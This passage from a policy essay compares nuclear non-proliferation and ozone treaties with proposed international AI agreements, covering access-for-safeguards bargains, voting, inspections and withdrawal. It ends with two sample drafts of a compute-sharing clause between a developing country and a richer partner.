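Article IV names no amount, date or fund, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, but it pays for most of this from voluntary contributions. According to Stauffacher, people in the Global South widely believe the promise has not been fully kept.

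India's case also made suppliers more cautious. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls, which some developing countries saw as a retreat from Article IV. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual rules, so India could buy nuclear fuel and technology without joining the treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb to get such access could fairly doubt that they had gained much by doing so.

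The dispute over Article VI is more serious. The nuclear powers point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and that the article requires them only to negotiate. Their critics reply that all five still have their weapons after more than half a century and are modernising them. The International Court of Justice came closer to the critics' view in 1996, when it advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

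The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty in 2014. Its case against the United Kingdom failed on the president's casting vote, because the court found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began. The critics seem right that the bargain has been lopsided. Non-nuclear states must keep their promise every day and prove it to inspectors, while the nuclear states' promise has no deadline.

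The Montreal Protocol's members made its promise easier to check in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Rich members contribute on a scale based on the one the UN uses for its budget. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

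The Fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. Finke (2026) counts 198 ratifications of the Protocol's parent convention in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The UN-backed 2022 scientific assessment reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals, and projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040.

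The Fund was only one reason for the Protocol's success. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But India, which refused to join the NPT, joined the Protocol once it included money and a credible way of paying it.

### AI proposals that trade access for safeguards

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would lead a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and coordinating export controls so that outsiders can't undermine the first two commitments. Members that broke their commitments could lose access to advanced chips and models.

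O'Keefe has learned from complaints about Article IV, so he wants the countries that would receive the benefits to take the lead in describing what they want and to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. They could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. But he doesn't specify amounts, and without them his second commitment could draw the same complaints as Article IV.

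*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stricter exchange, in which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This gives governments a clear reason to regulate, but also gives the agency power over countries that want the chips for hospitals and have no plans to train a frontier model. A fairer version would let uncertified countries buy enough chips for ordinary uses.

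In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things a rich country could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. They think tying these benefits to safety rules could persuade more countries to cooperate. But they warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, and that a powerful country could use it to push a weaker one into policies against its interests.

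The agreement should therefore list the grounds for withdrawing a benefit and limit them to safety. Otherwise a donor could withdraw one to punish an unwelcome vote at the UN. Gomes argues that generosity also helps safety, because if countries face restrictions with no supervised alternative, demand moves to smugglers and unregulated providers. Subsidised access to monitored cloud computing would keep more of the activity where auditors can see it, although determined evaders would still go elsewhere.

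### Whether the access can be taken away

A promise of access is worth less if the supplier can end it at any time. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, describe access to AI chips, models and platforms as "fragile and reversible", and ask the G7 for binding access rights and continuity clauses. O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a country might accept chips or the weights of a powerful model, break its safety promises and keep what it had received, much as India kept the reactor.

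Both worries are reasonable, and which one applies depends largely on the kind of benefit.

| Benefit | Can the supplier take it back? | Can the recipient keep it after breaking the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | No |
| Time on a foreign cluster | Yes, at once | Only the results it has already saved |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centre | No, unless they have a remote lock, though it can refuse spare parts and new sales | Yes |
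| A downloaded open-weight model | No | Yes |
| Money | Only future payments | Yes |

No row suits both sides completely, but a drafter can combine rows. A country could receive open models and money for training outright, since neither is likely to help it build a superweapon. It could get time on a large cluster in regular instalments, so that each side has only one instalment at risk at a time.

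Even this promise is hard to enforce. If it is in a contract with a cloud company, the contract will usually excuse the company when its government forbids the service. The government itself therefore has to make the promise, preferably in a treaty. A treaty still can't force the government to keep it, because few governments accept the authority of a court that could order them to reopen a data centre to foreigners.

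The Montreal Protocol has a more practical remedy. It says that developing countries' ability to meet their duties "will depend upon" the promised money and technology. A country that has done what it can, but can't comply because the help was inadequate, may notify the other members without first winning a lawsuit against the donors. The members then have to decide what to do, and in the meantime nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

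In an AI agreement, this remedy should cover only what the country owes its supplier, such as sharing its cluster's records. The country still has a duty not to endanger other people, even if the supplier cuts off its computing time.

### Who decides

The stronger side may reasonably refuse to let many recipients decide how its money is spent, and the weaker side may reasonably refuse to let a few donors judge whether it has complied. Requiring unanimous agreement protects both sides, but it also lets any member block a decision, including the member accused of breaking the rules.

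If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus on changing a reduction schedule, the change needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries. Suppose 40 developing countries and 10 others vote. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, the developing countries could pass a change with 34 votes and no support from the others. Under the Protocol's rule, they also need six of the other 10. The executive committee of the Protocol's fund has seven members from each group.

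An equal vote can't help much if one side wrote all the options. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One explanation for its failure, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. A committee that never changes its largest member's drafts would be one sign of the same problem in an AI body.

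There is also some evidence that people follow a rule more willingly if they chose it. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) by having students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a different partner from the group each round. Each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other player got 10.

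After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's 60 points to 48, so a player whose partner cooperated now scored higher by cooperating too. A computer then randomly either counted the votes or ignored them and chose the rule itself. The students learned which rule would apply and whether the group or the computer had chosen it, and then played ten more rounds.

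In the first round with the fine, about 72 per cent of students cooperated if their group had chosen it and about 50 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap arose because groups that chose the fine contained more people who wanted it, and such people may be more cooperative anyway. The random override let the researchers correct for this by comparing students who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, about 82 per cent cooperated when the group chose it and about 58 per cent when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, whether the group or the computer chose it made little difference.

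The vote may have worked partly because supporters learned from it that others in the group wanted to cooperate, which states usually learn during negotiations anyway. The students also had equal votes, the same payoffs and no voters at home to answer to, and a computer imposed the rule, not a rival who gained from it. A government might resent a rival's rule more than the students resented the computer's, or it might comply out of fear no matter who wrote the rule. The experiment gives some reason to expect better compliance from countries that wanted a rule and helped to choose it, but no reason to expect a vote to win over those who were outvoted.

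### Who is inspected

The NPT requires inspections only of the weaker side. Non-nuclear members must let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear powers have voluntarily opened some civilian sites, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to. They argue that there is little point in checking whether a country that already has nuclear weapons is secretly building them. That argument doesn't address whether the nuclear powers are keeping their disarmament commitment under Article VI.

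The purpose of inspections should therefore decide who is inspected. If they are meant to prevent dangerous training runs, they should cover any data centre that could run one, whoever owns it. If the deal also promises access, the recipient needs to inspect the supplier's delivery records. Reciprocal inspections can differ in detail. For example, a country with military secrets might let inspectors from a third state into its data centre and have them report only whether it complied.

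Inspections of AI chips depend partly on unfinished technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that don't yet exist at the standard needed, such as meters built into chips and ways to prove how much computing a training run used without exposing secrets. Violations of the Montreal Protocol were easier to detect because scientists could sample the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Secret training runs can't be detected this way, so until better tools exist, an agreement has to rely on visits, purchase records and electricity use. It also shouldn't punish a weaker country for failing to prove something that no country can yet prove.

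It is a warning sign if inspectors visit only the weaker party's sites, or keep asking for commercial data that isn't mentioned in any safety rule. A lack of findings is a less reliable sign, because inspectors who find nothing may be doing their job well or looking in the wrong places.

### How the terms are revised

The NPT required its members to decide in 1995, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of periods. Many non-nuclear states had reason to prefer a series, because each renewal would let them ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, and so did many non-nuclear states that worried their neighbours would prepare to build bombs if the treaty might lapse.

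The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. In return, the members agreed on stronger reviews every five years, disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. The Middle East zone doesn't exist, and the 2015 review conference ended without agreement because of disputes over it. The non-nuclear states had exchanged a recurring source of leverage for promises they couldn't enforce.

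They may still have been right to do so, since a lapse would have endangered them too. But they could have asked for the promised steps before giving up the right to reconsider, or for an extension that became permanent only once the test ban was in force.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by double majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The same division would suit AI. A committee could adjust a training threshold quickly as methods improve, while a new kind of duty, such as opening hospitals to inspection, would need fresh consent.

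### How a party leaves

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state decides this for itself and must give three months' notice. (Finke gives six months, but the treaty says three.)

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 during a dispute over inspections, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke reports that many members don't recognise the withdrawal, but their refusal has done little to restrain North Korea.

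The treaty doesn't cover what happens to equipment that a state acquired as a member after it leaves. An AI agreement could require a departing country to return subsidised chips or keep them under inspection. MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence goes further, which weakens the claim that its members continue to consent. A reasonable limit is to let a country keep anything it had before joining or bought at full price.

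Finke examines exit from a broader agreement, in which the NATO countries and China limit the compute used to train a model. He uses four standards to judge possible conditions for raising the limit. A condition should track the real danger, leave states enough control, be easy to verify and have worked before. He ranks the standards in that order.

Each option he considers has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may pass while the danger remains, and companies could prepare for a burst of training the day after. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that much stronger systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its conclusions.

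Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties hadn't agreed on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

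Those terms suit large powers better than small ones. If the parties can't agree after five years, the side that can manage without the agreement has the advantage. Four months' notice may also be too short for a country that has moved its hospitals onto a partner's computers. A compute-sharing agreement could require twelve months' notice from the supplier and four from the recipient. The supplier might object that twelve months gives a hostile recipient time to misuse the computers, so the supplier should keep a separate power to stop dangerous work immediately.

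### A compute-sharing clause, drafted twice

Suppose a developing country, the Host, has a national cluster of 10,000 AI chips, and a richer country, the Partner, has one of 100,000. The Host agrees to place 20 per cent of its cluster, or 2,000 chips, under joint oversight in return for guaranteed access to the Partner's cluster. The Host still uses the 2,000 chips, but a committee has to approve the work. This makes sense as a safety measure only if those are the only chips the Host has linked closely enough for large training runs. Otherwise the Host could run the dangerous work on the other 8,000.

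The Partner's lawyers might begin with this:

1. The Host places 20 per cent of its cluster under joint oversight on the day of signature.
2. The Partner will make reasonable efforts to give the Host access to the Partner's cluster, subject to availability and to the Partner's laws and policies.
3. The Partner appoints two members of the oversight committee and the Host appoints one. The committee may refuse any work on the overseen chips.
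4. The Partner may inspect the Host's cluster at any time.
5. The agreement continues until both parties decide to end it.

The Host has definite obligations from the first day, while the Partner only has to make an effort, which it can reduce by changing its own policies. Oversight is called "joint", but the Partner always wins the vote. If the Partner's next government cuts off access after eight months, the Host must still admit inspectors and ask permission, and it can't leave without the Partner's agreement. These terms would give the Partner roughly the bargain that the nuclear powers got in 1995.

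A fairer draft would read:

1. **Delivery.** The Partner supplies 10 million chip-hours on its cluster within 60 days of the agreement's entry into force, and 10 million in every quarter after that. Joint oversight begins when the Host confirms that the first million are usable. The Host may not withhold confirmation unreasonably.
2. **Vote.** Each party appoints two members of the oversight committee, and those four choose a fifth from a third country. If they can't agree within 30 days, an international body named in the annex chooses. The committee decides by majority and may refuse work only if it breaks a safety rule in the annex.
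3. **Inspection.** Each party may inspect the other's cluster four times a year on 72 hours' notice. Inspectors may check compliance with the annex and the records of chip-hours delivered. They may not copy models or commercial data.
4. **Suspension.** If the Host receives less than 90 per cent of a quarter's chip-hours for any reason, and the Partner doesn't make up the shortfall within 30 days, the Host may suspend joint oversight until it does. The Partner may stop work that it believes breaks the annex for up to 14 days. Unless the committee confirms the breach, the Partner must then restore access and replace the lost hours. No suspension allows either party to do work that the annex prohibits.
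5. **Review.** After three years, the parties review the agreement using the delivery and inspection records. If they haven't agreed on new terms six months later, either may leave on twelve months' notice. Access and oversight both continue until the notice ends.

Ten million chip-hours a quarter is about what 4,600 chips produce running continuously. Putting a number in the text lets both sides see by the end of each quarter whether the Partner has delivered. The words "for any reason" matter because the compute could be lost without anyone breaking a promise. Stauffacher describes how strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 cut off banking and transport in neighbouring countries that weren't involved in the fighting. If something similar happened to the Partner's cluster, the Host would lose what it was getting in return for the oversight.

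The Partner gives up less than it may fear. It can still stop a dangerous job at once, and it keeps the inspections that the safety case requires. If it doesn't want to admit the Host's inspectors, inspectors from the fifth member's country could do the work. The parties also have to decide who pays for the inspections. Under the cost-sharing standards described earlier, the Partner would pay most of the bill.

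The suspension clause is weakest if the Partner doesn't care much about the oversight, because it could then end the access and lose little that it values. To protect the Host, the Partner could deposit $40 million with a neutral bank, which would pay the Host for missing hours for up to six months. This assumes a price of $2 a chip-hour, at which a quarter's access is worth $20 million. The Host could use the money to rent computers elsewhere, if the Partner's export controls didn't stop other companies from serving it.

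If the Partner refuses to sign the second draft at the same price, the Host could offer to accept fewer hours in return for a firm promise. Eight million guaranteed chip-hours are worth more to the Host than ten million promised on "reasonable efforts" if it expects to receive less than 80 per cent of the ten million. They may be worth more even if it expects to receive 90 per cent, because a hospital can plan around a smaller supply more easily than around one that may stop without warning.
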